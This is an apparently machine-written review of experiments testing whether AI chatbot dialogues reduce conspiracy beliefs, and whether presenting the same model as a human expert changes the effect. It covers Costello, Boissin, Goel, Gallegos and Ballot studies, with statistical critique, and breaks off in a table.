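# AI debunking of conspiracy beliefs when the AI is presented as a human expert

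## The 2024 debunking experiments and the question they left open

A short text conversation with an AI language model can make people less confident in a conspiracy theory they believe. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found no significant difference in that effect when they introduced the same model as an "expert" instead of an AI. Their finding bears on whether the facts alone change people's minds or whether it also matters that a machine delivers them.

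A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies to whatever a user types. Conspiracy theories explain events as the work of powerful people plotting in secret with bad intent. By past estimates, as many as half of Americans believe in them, according to Costello, Pennycook and Rand in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, the manuscript of a September 2024 article in *Science*. Their experiments started this line of work.

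### Why facts seemed useless

Psychologists had reasons to expect that evidence would not shift such beliefs. One is the view that people adopt conspiracy theories to meet needs for certainty, security, control over their surroundings, and a sense of being unique. Their place in a group may also depend on the belief. On this view, these stakes lead believers into motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach the conclusion they want. If so, it should be nearly impossible to talk them out of the belief with facts.

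Another reason is that a conspiracy theory already assumes that powerful people are hiding the truth, so believers can take an official denial as further evidence of a cover-up. Boissin and colleagues describe such theories as self-reinforcing (others say self-sealing), because believers treat evidence against the plot as proof that it goes deeper. Believers may also suspect that whoever offers the evidence is part of the plot.

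Results from earlier attempts were consistent with this pessimism. O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, reviewed 25 studies with a total of 7,179 participants and found that most interventions did not change conspiracy beliefs. The most effective ones taught critical thinking or encouraged an analytical mindset. *Fighting fire with fire*, a paper on warning people about conspiracy theories in advance, calls the overall picture "modest and mixed".

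Costello and colleagues suspected that the corrections themselves were at fault. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, much of it wrong, and two people who hold the same theory may hold it for different reasons, so a stock rebuttal misses most of what convinces either of them. David Rand, a cognitive scientist at MIT and one of the three authors, described the usual debate in a public discussion, *Using AI to Engage People about Conspiracy Beliefs* (Hendrix, 2024). The believer brings up an obscure detail that the expert has never heard of, and the expert can only say that it sounds bogus, which persuades nobody. A language model trained on much of what people have written online about the Kennedy assassination or the September 11 attacks is harder to catch unprepared this way.

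### How a debunking dialogue works

The experiments ran inside an online survey. Participants first described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found credible, then set out the evidence or events that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo, then the newest version of OpenAI's GPT-4, summarised each participant's theory in one sentence. Participants rated their confidence that this sentence was true on a scale from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The sentence is the participant's focal belief, and a "point" is one unit of the scale. The researchers analysed only people who had described a genuine conspiracy theory, rated it at least 50, and agreed that the model's summary was accurate.

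Participants were then randomly assigned to a treatment or control group, and all were told they would talk to an advanced AI. In the treatment group, the model was instructed to persuade the participant, in simple language, that the theory lacked support. It also had the participant's stated reasons and rating, so its first message could address them directly. The conversation lasted three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. The model's replies often ran to hundreds of words, with lists and headings, and each appeared all at once after a delay. In the control group, the same model discussed the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. Afterwards, everyone rated the focal belief again. A debunking dialogue is a conversation like the one in the treatment group, in which a model uses facts and evidence to argue against a belief the participant has just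 described.

Rand described one such exchange in the discussion with Hendrix. A participant was completely certain that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, because World Trade Center 7 had collapsed although no plane hit it, and because President Bush barely reacted when an aide whispered the news to him. The model confirmed both observations and responded that debris from one of the towers had set the building on fire, and that Bush was trying not to cause a panic. The participant then objected that burning jet fuel isn't hot enough to melt steel. The model confirmed that the fuel burns at about 1,000 degrees Celsius and steel melts at about 1,500, but added that steel has already lost half its strength at 650. The participant's rating fell from 100 to 40.

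### The size of the effect

Most people moved less than that. In the first study, belief in the focal theory fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, which used slightly different wording, the gap was 12.3 points. Relative to starting levels, belief dropped by about 21 and 19 per cent in the two treatment groups and moved by 1 and 3 per cent in the control groups. The "20 per cent" in most accounts of the work comes from these figures, which are based on 2,190 believers by the manuscript's count. In the first study, just over a quarter of the treatment group ended up below the midpoint of the scale, leaning towards thinking their own theory false, compared with 2.4 per cent of the control group.

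The effect's durability surprised the researchers. They followed up with the first study's participants after ten days and again after two months, and found no significant return to the old belief. Because the people who missed the follow-ups might have been the ones who relapsed, Costello and colleagues also repeated the analysis assuming that all of them had returned to their original level of belief. A gap of 12.7 points remained. The effect was weaker among people more committed to their theory. Among participants who gave their theory the highest possible importance for their view of the world, the gap was 5.8 points, which was still statistically significant.

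To check whether the model was persuading people by inventing things, the researchers hired a professional fact-checker, who checked all 128 claims in a set of example conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. These conversations covered the main topics but were a small sample of a very large number of dialogues. A second, unplanned check came from the 1.2 per cent of participants who named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall significantly. The estimate is extremely imprecise because the group was so small, but it differs significantly from the result for the other theories.

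In 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the article, a notice that alerts readers to a problem the journal is still examining. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the manuscript and the published analysis code applied the screening criteria inconsistently, and that a code-merging error had left surplus rows in the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand told the journal that a corrected analysis matches the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In the corrected data archive they posted on 29 September 2026, the main analyses include 2,044 people and still show a fall in belief of about 20 per cent, which was still present two months later.

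Independent replication is stronger evidence here than the authors' own reanalysis, because it uses new data and so avoids any errors in the original data file. Political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students have reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

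### Message or messenger

Every participant in the 2024 experiments knew they were talking to an AI. The researchers disclosed this to avoid deception, although earlier work had mostly found people less receptive to corrections and advice labeled as coming from an AI. The control group also talked to an AI, so comparing the groups shows the effect of having an AI argue against the belief, but cannot separate the effect of the argument from that of the speaker. The experiments therefore leave open whether a human who could present the same facts would be as persuasive.

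Costello and colleagues argued that debunking dialogues work because of the relevant facts and arguments they supply (the content explanation). They pointed out that the conversations consisted mainly of fact-based argument and that the changes in belief lasted. Psychologists of persuasion distinguish between a "central route", on which people weigh the arguments, and a "peripheral route", on which they react to surface cues such as who is speaking, and changes of mind by the central route tend to last. The inference is reasonable but indirect, as Costello and colleagues acknowledged, because each conversation mixed argument with social cues, which makes the process of belief change hard to confirm.

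The data on trust didn't settle the question either. Participants who trusted generative AI more also changed their minds more, which would fit with deference to the machine. But so did participants who trusted institutions more, so the pattern may reflect a general readiness to believe sources. And even among people with minimal trust in AI, belief fell by an estimated 7 to 14 points or so.

The rival view, the AI-authority explanation, holds that debunking dialogues work because people defer to an AI they see as knowledgeable, neutral or unthreatening. Nautilus' *Conspiracy Theorists Can Be Deprogrammed* (2025) quotes a *Washington Post* column by Annie Duke, a cognitive psychologist and poker champion, who suspected that talking to a machine "didn't trigger identity in the same way". Duke argued that people may see a human opponent as someone they stand in opposition to, and close their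 minds. Thomas Costello told Nautilus that he often heard this idea after the first paper came out.

In the May 2024 discussion with Hendrix, Rand thought it "quite likely" that people were less defensive because they were talking to AI. He also accepted that participants might have seen the chatbot as more objective than a person, a possibility raised in Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024). The team had not yet compared an AI label with a human one because it would mean deceiving people, and because the model produced so much text so quickly that nobody would have believed a human was typing it.

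In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) described three ways an AI source might have an advantage, and therefore predicted that debunking would work better when labelled as coming from an AI than from a human.

The most familiar is the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people credit a computer with qualities they associate with machines, such as accuracy and lack of bias. Ballot and colleagues point to research in which Republican partisans rated news and fact-checks as less biased when they were credited to an AI. *For Me or Against Me* reports a related pattern outside politics, in which people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer, and accepted it more readily, when it came from an AI than when it came from a human. Being told that a theory one believes is false resembles receiving an unfavourable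 decision, though the two experiences are not quite the same.

Another possible explanation is that people lose face when they admit a mistake to another person, and those who feel that loss tend to disparage the critic and then the criticism. They can admit a mistake to a computer without it thinking less of them. The researchers cite work on chatbots in mental health care and alcohol counselling, where users raise stigmatised topics more freely because their reputation is not at risk.

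The remaining possible mechanism is reactance, the tendency to become irritated and counterargue when people feel somebody is pushing them. Reactance weakens when there are fewer signs of a human presence, so a message from a machine should provoke less of it and leave people more open to the evidence.

Much other research points the opposite way. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* links algorithm aversion, a preference for a human over a machine, to subjective or moral tasks, where people think a machine's lack of mind and feeling counts against it. In *Me vs. the machine*, researchers showed participants identical advice written by ChatGPT but told some of them that another online worker had written it. Those who knew the true source rated the advice less effective, lower in quality and less authentic. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking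 Cessation Campaigns* describes an experiment in which people rated AI-written pro-vaccination messages above real ones from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until they learned which was which. Ji and Zhang's studies of corrections to health misinformation are the closest to debunking. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that an "AI-written" label made these corrections less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for part of the loss. Boissin and colleagues also knew of a working paper by Goel and colleagues in which a human expert label did better.

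Conspiracy beliefs don't fit neatly into either of these literatures because they can combine factual questions, such as whether jet fuel can weaken steel, with questions that feel moral, such as whether one's government murders its citizens. People may trust a machine on the factual questions.

The explanations predict different results if the same model is presented as human and nothing else changes. If the AI-authority explanation is right, belief should fall less, because participants would think they were talking to a person, who might have an agenda and in front of whom it is embarrassing to back down. If people discount what machines say, belief should fall more, and the 2024 figures would understate the effect the same arguments can have. The simplest content explanation predicts about the same fall under either label, because the facts are the same. But the fall could also be the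 same if the speaker mattered, because a machine's advantages and people's dislike of machines could cancel out.

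## The 2025 experiment: design, results and what the null result rules out

To test whether it matters who people believe they are talking to, Boissin and colleagues designed a chat interface in which a chatbot could plausibly pass for a person. Every participant used it, including those who knew they were talking to an AI. The model was GPT-4o, a successor to the one in the 2024 experiments, and the debunking dialogue lasted two rounds instead of three.

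### One model under two labels

The researchers randomly told participants that they would be talking to either an AI or an "expert". This description, true or not, is the source label. Separately, they randomly set the model's style to either neutral or close to the way a person talks. Changing the style alters the text that participants read. Because changing the label doesn't change the model's instructions, a larger fall in belief under one label would probably be due to what participants thought they were talking to.

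The experiment also covered beliefs that don't involve a conspiracy. Participants who named no conspiracy theory instead described something they believed that most experts would probably reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim, and GPT-4o checked that it conflicted with expert opinion. Boissin and colleagues call these epistemically unwarranted beliefs. The type of belief participants discussed depended on whether they named a conspiracy theory, not on random assignment, so any difference between the two groups may come from the people as much as from the beliefs.

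Unlike the 2024 experiments, the 2025 experiment had no control group that chatted about an unrelated subject. This makes the size of the falls in belief less certain, because people who qualify for a study by giving a high rating tend to give a slightly lower one the next time. The drift is probably small, since *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reported a fall of only 1.4 points in a control group. It should also be about the same under both labels, so it should have little effect on the comparison between them.

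The article reports no follow-up either, which leaves open whether falls that were equal on the day were still equal a month later.

### From 8,274 recruits to 955 participants

The researchers recruited 8,274 people through Lucid, an online marketplace for survey participants. Their dropout statistics imply that 3,631 of them received a label. Of those, 1,997 finished the study and 955 entered the analysis.

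Most of the exclusions came from the group without a conspiracy theory. The researchers removed 507 people who offered no belief that GPT-4o recognised as epistemically suspect, 221 whose belief did not conflict with expert consensus, 94 who had rated their belief below 50, and 54 who thought the model had restated it inaccurately. In the conspiracy group, they removed 135 for low confidence and 51 for an inaccurate restatement. These figures add up to 1,062, but the sample shrank by only 1,042, from 1,997 to 955, so some participants probably failed more than one test. The final sample had 506 people with a conspiracy belief and 449 with an epistemically unwarranted one.

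The team set these criteria in advance and applied them to answers people gave before the conversation, so the exclusions should not favour either label. But the results come from a heavily filtered group.

### What happened to belief

Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, or 11.81 per cent of the starting rating, and belief in the other unwarranted claims fell by 5 points, or 5.96 per cent. Some press coverage confused the percentages with points. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, gave the falls as about 12 and 6 percentage points.

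The drop in belief in conspiracy theories was smaller than the 12-to-17-point gaps between treatment and control groups in 2024. The new experiment used a shorter conversation, a different model and a different pool of participants. Any of these could explain the smaller drop, and the design can't separate their effects.

Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. Boissin and colleagues also found no interactions, meaning no sign that a label worked better with one style or one kind of belief. All these tests had p-values above 0.25, so chance alone would produce differences as large as those observed more than a quarter of the time. Belief fell significantly in every condition.

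The label may have affected how people wrote. Participants in the AI group used slightly fewer distinct words (an estimated 4.6 fewer, p = 0.032), but their sentence structure and use of argumentative connectives did not differ significantly. This fits earlier findings that people simplify their language for machines. If the difference is real, it would also mean that participants noticed the label, even if it did not affect how far they changed their minds. But the analysis was exploratory and covered several language features, so the p-value is weak evidence.

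Boissin and colleagues conclude that debunking dialogues work because of the facts and evidence they present. They add that a human expert who could assemble the same facts on the spot and present them as calmly should do equally well, though they doubt that most people could do this. They also cite a meta-analysis that found no consistent advantage for human or AI sources in changing attitudes and behaviour. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues cite the 2025 experiment as evidence that the effect "does not rely on deference to AI as a source".

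AI debunking does not seem to need an AI label to work, since belief in conspiracies also fell when the researchers presented the model as a human expert. The experiment gives much weaker support for the claim that the label makes no difference at all.

### The largest label effect the data allow

A null result is a finding of no statistically significant difference. It can mean that there is no difference, or that the study was too imprecise to detect one. An equivalence test is more informative because it tests whether the true difference is smaller than a limit chosen beforehand. The article reports no such test. The limits below are rough estimates, based on its published numbers, of how large a label effect could have gone undetected, and Boissin and colleagues do not state them.

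After adjustment for starting ratings, conspiracy beliefs fell by 5.11 points more than the other kind of belief (95 per cent confidence interval 2.75 to 7.48). The interval extends about 2.4 points either side of the estimate, which implies a standard error of about 1.2 points. The label divided the same 955 people into two groups of roughly similar size, so the standard error of its effect should be about the same.

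A p-value above 0.25 means that the estimated label effect was less than about 1.15 standard errors, or 1.4 points, from zero. Adding the margin of 2.4 points gives 3.8, so an average label effect of more than about 4 points in either direction is unlikely. That limit is about half the average fall across the whole sample, which was about 7.6 points.

For conspiracy theories alone, the limit is looser. With only 506 people, the margin of error grows to about 3.2 points. The estimated effect of the label on conspiracy beliefs could also have been as large as about 2.8 points without the interaction between label and belief type reaching significance. Adding the two gives a limit near 6 points, which is the difference between a fall of 13 points under one label and 7 under the other, with an average fall of 10. The 5.88-point advantage that Ballot and colleagues later found for an explicitly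 human label is just under this limit.

These results count against the most extreme version of the AI-authority explanation. If people were persuaded only because they thought a machine was speaking, belief should hardly have fallen in the expert group. Even at the limit of what the results allow, it fell by about 7 points there. The results don't rule out a milder version, in which the machine's reputation adds 2 or 3 points to the effect of the facts. They also don't rule out the reverse, that people discount a machine slightly and would listen a little more to a person.

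### A Bayes factor of half a million

Boissin and colleagues also argue for the null from an analysis that they added afterwards, in which they compared two statistical models of the final rating. The simple model used only the starting rating and the kind of belief as predictors, while the full model also included the label, the style and all the interactions. The Bayes factor was 518,181 in favour of no effect of label or style, which means that the observed data were about half a million times more probable under the simple model.

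The factor of 518,181 reflects the combined evidence against six terms that the simple model leaves out: the label, the style, the interaction between them, the interaction of each with the kind of belief, and the interaction of all three. It therefore isn't overwhelming proof that the label alone is irrelevant. Each term that predicts effects absent from the data lowers a model's support, and these reductions multiply. Split evenly among the six terms, the factor would be about 9 for each (9⁶ = 531,441). The true shares are unlikely to be equal, so this only gives a sense of scale.

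Odds of 9 to 1 are decent evidence, but they do not rule out a modest effect. *Just the Facts* reports almost the same Bayes factor, 8.75, in favour of no difference between an ordinary debunking dialogue and one that the researchers presented as a debate. The 95 per cent credible interval for that difference still ran from −3.6 to 4.9 points, and Costello and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons in their study could detect only large differences. A Bayes factor also depends on the fuller model's prior distribution of effect sizes. If that prior gives most weight to large effects, the Bayes factor can favour no effect even when there is a small one.

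### What participants took "expert" to mean

Both calculations assume that participants in the expert group thought they were talking to a human. The researchers never told them the expert was human, but left them to assume it. At the end of the study, the researchers asked an open question and checked the answers for signs of whether participants thought their partner was a human or an AI. In the expert group, 45 per cent used language that clearly implied a human partner, 21 per cent suspected an AI, and 34 per cent wrote too little to tell.

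Boissin and colleagues checked whether these suspicions could explain the null result. They repeated the main analysis controlling for suspicion, and then without the people who had suspected an AI, and found no significant differences between conditions either time. Belief change also did not differ significantly between participants who thought the partner was human and those who thought it was an AI.

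The researchers acknowledge that these checks have a weakness, because people revealed their suspicions only after the conversation. Someone who found the arguments unconvincing may have decided for that reason that a machine had written them. Removing suspicious participants would then remove stubborn people from the expert group but leave similar people in the AI group, so the comparison would no longer be between randomly formed groups.

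Suspicion also widens the limits on the label effect. Among the participants whose answers were clear enough to classify, about a third suspected an AI. If the same was true of the whole expert group, and these people reacted as they would have under the AI label, the observed difference between the labels would be only about two thirds of the difference that a convincing human label would make. The average limit would then rise from about 4 points to 5 or 6, and the limit for conspiracy theories from 6 to nearly 9, which is almost as large as the whole 10-point fall. These are outer bounds, and the most likely values are much closer to zero.

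A more basic difficulty is that the word "expert" changes two things at once, because it suggests both that the source is human and that they know the subject. If people resist correction from a human but respect expertise, the two effects could cancel out and leave no difference. The label suits the practical question of whether a knowledgeable human could do what the model does, but it is less suited to testing whether being a machine helps. That would call for a human label without the expertise, or for an AI and a human presented as equally expert.

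### The people who left

Attrition, the loss of participants after assignment to a condition, was high. In the expert group 47.50 per cent left, compared with 42.69 per cent in the AI group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, 2.86 per cent left, but that figure covers only eligible people who had reached the AI conversation.

Uneven attrition can undo the benefit of random assignment. Perhaps some people left the expert group because they dislike lectures from experts or saw through the pretence. Those who remained would then be easier to persuade than those who remained in the AI group, which could hide a real advantage of the AI label.

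Boissin and colleagues counted everyone who dropped out as having no change in belief, as they had in 2024, and again found no significant effect of label or style. This assumption is cautious for testing whether debunking works, because it can only make the average fall in belief smaller. It is much less cautious for comparing labels, because adding zeros to both groups brings their averages closer together. If 45 per cent of the people in each group count as zeros, a true difference of 4 points among those who stayed shrinks to about 2.

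Going by the two dropout rates, about 8 per cent of the people who stayed in the AI group would have left if they had received the expert label. In the worst case for the null result, these are the people whom the conversation moved least, and leaving them out to make the groups comparable would raise the average fall in the AI group by about 2 or 3 points. The real distortion from uneven dropout is probably much smaller, since people leave online surveys for many reasons unrelated to stubbornness. But a bias of even 1 or 2 points matters when the question is whether a label effect is zero or 3 points.

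### Where a label might still matter

Esther Boissin, the lead author, described the result to Dolan more cautiously than the article does. She said the label did not limit persuasion in this setting, but "this does not mean that source effects never matter". The team planned harder tests, such as presenting the AI as an adversary or as a source people have little reason to trust.

Rand has since told The Wall Street Journal about a related experiment, not yet written up at the time, in which the AI was affirming, neutral or condescending. The affirming and neutral versions worked equally well. The condescending version was somewhat less effective when participants knew they were talking to an AI. When the researchers introduced it as an expert, condescension made people less interested in talking but did not weaken the effect. If that result holds up, the label can matter when the speaker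 is rude. The 2025 experiment varied only how human the model sounded, so its null result applies to a polite conversation partner.

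## Other tests of a human label, 2025 to 2026

The word "expert" in the 2025 experiment implied both being human and having expertise. Three other teams have put human and AI labels on text from the same model, with wording that partly separates these qualities, and their results conflict.

### ChatGPT, an expert or a fellow respondent

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Influence?*, recruited 1,690 Americans who each held at least one false or unsupported belief. Everyone in the treatment groups talked to ChatGPT-4o for up to five rounds. The researchers told some that their partner was ChatGPT, some that it was an expert on the topic, and some that it was a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them.

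Many of the beliefs were political, such as the belief that voter fraud was widespread in the 2020 presidential election. Certainty fell under all three labels, and 29 per cent of participants switched to the accurate version of the belief. Only beliefs about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines did not shift, according to *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025).

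The expert label reduced certainty significantly more than the fellow-respondent label did. Both labels describe a human, so the difference points to expertise. The fellow-respondent and ChatGPT labels did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that a human label helps without expertise.

This fits poorly with the AI-authority explanation. If people defer to a machine because it seems knowledgeable and neutral, ChatGPT should be clearly more persuasive than a stranger who disagrees with them. People who saw AI as objective and knowledgeable should also have responded more strongly to the ChatGPT label, but Goel and colleagues found no evidence that they did.

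But the three labels only partly separate expertise from humanness. None of them described the chatbot as both an AI and an expert, so the experiment can't show whether expertise would help a machine as much as it helps a person. The fellow respondent was also an opponent from the start, which may have put people on guard. And a random stranger with detailed evidence on everything is less believable than an expert. If more people suspected that the fellow respondent was a machine, that label's results would move closer to those of the ChatGPT label.

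Goel reads the results as a preference for human experts over AI. The comparisons with the fellow respondent alone don't establish that, because the expert label can do significantly better than the fellow-respondent label, and the AI label not, even when the expert and AI labels don't differ significantly from each other. The conflict with Boissin and colleagues may also be small, since their experiment could have missed an expert advantage of up to about 4 points.

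### Equal expertise for the AI and the human

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave the AI and human sources the same credentials. Each of the 1,601 American participants read a single message rather than having a conversation. The message supported a policy on geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), drug imports, pay for college athletes or the legal liability of social media platforms. GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors by hand. One group read that the information came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", another that it came from "a policy expert trained in U.S. policy", and a third saw no author label.

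The messages shifted support for the policies by 9.74 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. The shift was 1.04 points larger with the human label than with the AI label, but the 95 per cent confidence interval (−0.80 to 2.89) included zero. The AI label and no label gave almost identical results.

Most participants believed the label they saw, with 94.6 per cent believing the AI label and 89.3 per cent the human one. That is a great advantage over the 2025 experiment, in which many people either suspected a machine or wrote too little to tell. The study is weaker as evidence about debunking, because Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which few people have firm views, so that the messages could shift opinions. They also collected their data in July 2024, when the public had less experience of AI.

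Within those limits, the interval nearly rules out an AI advantage but allows for some human advantage. Two other results also favor the human label. Older participants responded 3.13 points less to the AI label than to the human label, although age was only one of five characteristics the researchers examined. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who had not believed their label, the human advantage grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063).

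That second analysis excluded 57 people from the human-label group and 29 from the AI-label group. The gap may have grown because a label works better on people who believe it. But people who doubt that a human wrote something may also be harder to persuade in general, and excluding them would then make the human label look more effective than it is.

### COVID-19 theories and human speakers without expertise

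Ballot and colleagues returned to debunking dialogues and used human labels that claimed no expertise in the subject. They expected the AI label to have an advantage and thought that a sensitive topic like health would bring it out.

The final sample consisted of 554 people in the United States and Britain who had negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine. Each described a conspiracy theory about the pandemic that they found credible. The definition of a conspiracy theory was loose enough to include the claim that masks did not help, which does not require a conspiracy, and the idea that the virus came from a laboratory, which remains disputed.

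Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then argued against the theory for three rounds. One copy of the model wrote each reply and a second copy rewrote it to sound human, regardless of which label the participant had seen. Ballot and colleagues instructed the second copy to leave out compliments and rhetorical questions and to make small grammatical errors, as an expert in a hurry might. The control group talked to the model about their experiences with the fire department.

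The researchers told people in the human-label group that their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. They gave a backstory, for example that the conversation would help train journalists to discuss complicated topics. They also delayed the replies and ran the study only during office hours.

Belief fell by 7.06 points under the AI label and by 12.94 under the human label, and rose by 0.82 in the control group. The human label reduced belief by 5.88 points more than the AI label (95 per cent confidence interval 2.58 to 9.17), although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Which of the three human identities participants had seen made no difference.

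A cruder measure shows less of a difference. After the conversation, 12 per cent of the AI-label group (about 22 people) and 18 per cent of the human-label group (about 32) had dropped below the midpoint of the scale, against fewer than 1 per cent of the control group. The two label groups don't differ significantly. This hardly contradicts the larger difference, because counting only people who cross the midpoint discards most of the information in the ratings, such as a fall from 95 to 55.

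After the conversation, participants also rated the AI-labelled partner as less neutral than the supposed human, and as more of a threat to their self-image and to their freedom to make up their own minds. Ballot and colleagues had expected an AI to have the advantage on all three.

The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap these perceptions could explain. The human label raised ratings of neutrality by 0.68 on a seven-point scale, and each extra point of neutrality was associated with a final belief 5.65 points lower. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect through neutrality of about 3.9 points, out of a total effect of about 6 in this analysis. The remaining effect was not statistically significant.

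This result calls for caution because the researchers randomly assigned the labels but not the perceptions of neutrality. People may decide their partner was fair because they have just changed their minds. Participants who started with a stronger belief also rated their partner as less neutral, so the rating may partly reflect how sharply the partner disagreed with them. Ballot and colleagues add that they can't tell whether the AI label made the speaker seem less neutral than usual or whether students, journalists and trainee social workers seem unusually neutral.

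### Health, wariness of AI and other differences

Ballot and colleagues suggest that the label mattered here, and not in the 2025 experiment, because the stakes are higher in health. They cite research in which people object more strongly to algorithms in high-stakes health care than elsewhere, and trust medical advice less when it carries an AI label. Ji and Zhang's finding that an "AI-written" label weakened corrections of health misinformation fits this explanation.

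The researchers also suggest that people have become warier of AI. Disappointing experiences with chatbots, critical news coverage and worries about manipulation may have made machines seem less neutral than they once did. The researchers suspect that this wariness and the health topic reinforce each other.

They tested neither idea, which would have required a comparison with another topic or an earlier date. If people were wary of AI in general, an AI label should also have a negative effect outside health. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a test of AI disclosure in conversations about policy that ruled out effects larger than 3.7 points. This slightly favours the health explanation, but the test compared the labelled chatbot with the same chatbot unlabelled, not with a supposed human.

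The two debunking experiments also differ in what they told participants. Boissin and colleagues left people to infer that the "expert" was human, while Ballot and colleagues said so outright and gave a reason for the conversation. Someone who thinks they are helping a trainee practise may feel less lectured than someone a chatbot is trying to correct.

The rewritten text could also have made the debunking less effective when it was labeled as AI. The text was blunter than a chatbot's usual prose and contained mistakes, which people expect from a hurried person but not from a machine. Ballot and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely because Boissin and colleagues found no interaction between label and style, but that test was too imprecise to rule out an interaction of a few points.

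### The 87 people who doubted the human label

Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 participants from the human-label group, about a third of it, because they expressed doubts about talking to a human. They recruited others to reach their planned sample size, and kept 182 people in the group. They excluded nobody from the AI-label group for this reason, because its label was true.

The published gap therefore compares a full group with one that is missing its most suspicious members. How much this affects the gap depends on how those 87 people's beliefs changed, and the possible range can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

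If the belief of the other 87 people fell by 7.06 points, as in the AI-label group, the average fall for all 269 people would be (182 × 12.94 + 87 × 7.06) ÷ 269, or 11.0 points, and the gap between the labels would shrink from 5.88 points to about 4. If their belief did not change, the average fall would be (182 × 12.94) ÷ 269, or 8.8 points, and the gap would be 1.7. The standard error of the original gap was about 2 points in the researchers' more cautious analysis, so a gap of 4 points would be on the edge of statistical significance and a gap of 1.7 would be well short of it. For the gap to disappear completely, the 87 people's belief would have had to rise by about 5 points, which seems unlikely.

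A gap of 4 points would mean that the doubters responded like anyone else who thinks they are talking to a machine, and that the full 5.88 points is a fair estimate for people who believed the label.

The main problem is that the doubters may have been people whom nothing would have persuaded. If so, about a third of the AI-label group should have been equally stubborn, and belief among the rest of that group must have fallen by about 10.4 points to produce the average of 7.06. Belief fell by 12.94 points among people who thought they were talking to a human, so the label effect would be only about 2.5 points.

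Ballot and colleagues looked for signs of such a difference. The 87 and the people who stayed did not differ significantly in initial belief, age or education. The gender balance did differ, but the label effect remained significant after the researchers adjusted for gender. These checks are only partly reassuring, because a person can be suspicious and hard to persuade at any age or level of education. The researchers acknowledge that they may have kept the participants "most gullible to synthetic influence". None of the robustness checks in their supplement puts the 87 back into the comparison.

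Boissin and colleagues still found no significant difference between the labels after leaving out the people who had suspected an AI, so excluding doubters doesn't always produce a gap. In the COVID-19 study, the exclusion probably inflated the result somewhat but is unlikely to have created all of it.

### How the results compare

| Experiment | What participants received | Human label | Result |
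|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Conversation about a false or unsupported belief | Expert, or fellow respondent | Expert beat fellow respondent; ChatGPT did not |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conversation about a conspiracy theory or other unwarranted belief | "Expert", implicitly human | No significant difference; more than about 4 points either way unlikely |
| Gallegos and colleagues | One message about a policy | Policy expert | Human label 1.04 points ahead (−0.80 to 2.89) |
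| Ballot and colleagues | Conversation about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | Human label 5.88 points ahead (2.58 to 9.17), doubters excluded |

Expertise does not explain the pattern. The label of a human without expertise did no better than the ChatGPT label in the experiment by Goel and colleagues, but it did clearly better than the AI label on COVID-19. How firmly people believed the label may explain more. The largest gap comes from the only main analysis that excluded everyone who voiced doubts about the label, while the null result on conspiracy theories comes from an analysis that included them.

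The numbers are also closer than the headlines suggest. A human advantage of just under 3 points would be compatible with all three experiments that have numerical limits in the table. But there is no strong reason to expect the same advantage for a short message about college athletes and a long argument about vaccines.

Some evidence from other settings favours an AI source. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes online debates in which people who thought their opponent was an AI had 37 per cent higher odds of moving towards the opponent's view. But the study did not assign those beliefs at random, and participants may have concluded that they were facing an AI because the arguments had persuaded them. *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* reports that people making sports assessments felt more confident when the information they received carried an AI label rather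 than an expert label, but feeling more confident in a sports assessment is very different from giving up a belief one has defended.

In the four experiments that randomly assigned the label and measured persuasion, the AI label was never significantly more persuasive than a human one. The interval that Gallegos and colleagues report extends to an AI advantage of less than 1 point. The interval from Ballot and colleagues excludes any AI advantage, though their comparison omitted people who doubted the human label.

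## Evidence on content, trust and perceived motives, to November 2026

Comparing the "AI" and "human expert" labels doesn't show why a debunking dialogue works under either one. In other experiments, nearly all participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the researchers varied what the model wrote, how they introduced it, or what participants thought it was trying to do.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

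The most direct test of the content explanation is *Just the Facts*. Its November 2026 version covers two experiments with 2,193 Americans, all of whom believed a conspiracy theory. In the first, Costello and colleagues gave 333 people a close copy of the 2024 dialogue, using GPT-4. Seven smaller groups got the same procedure, each with one feature altered. Comparing each group's fall in belief with that of the 333 shows whether the altered feature contributed to the effect.

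| Version | What changed | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 |
| No Facts | The model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
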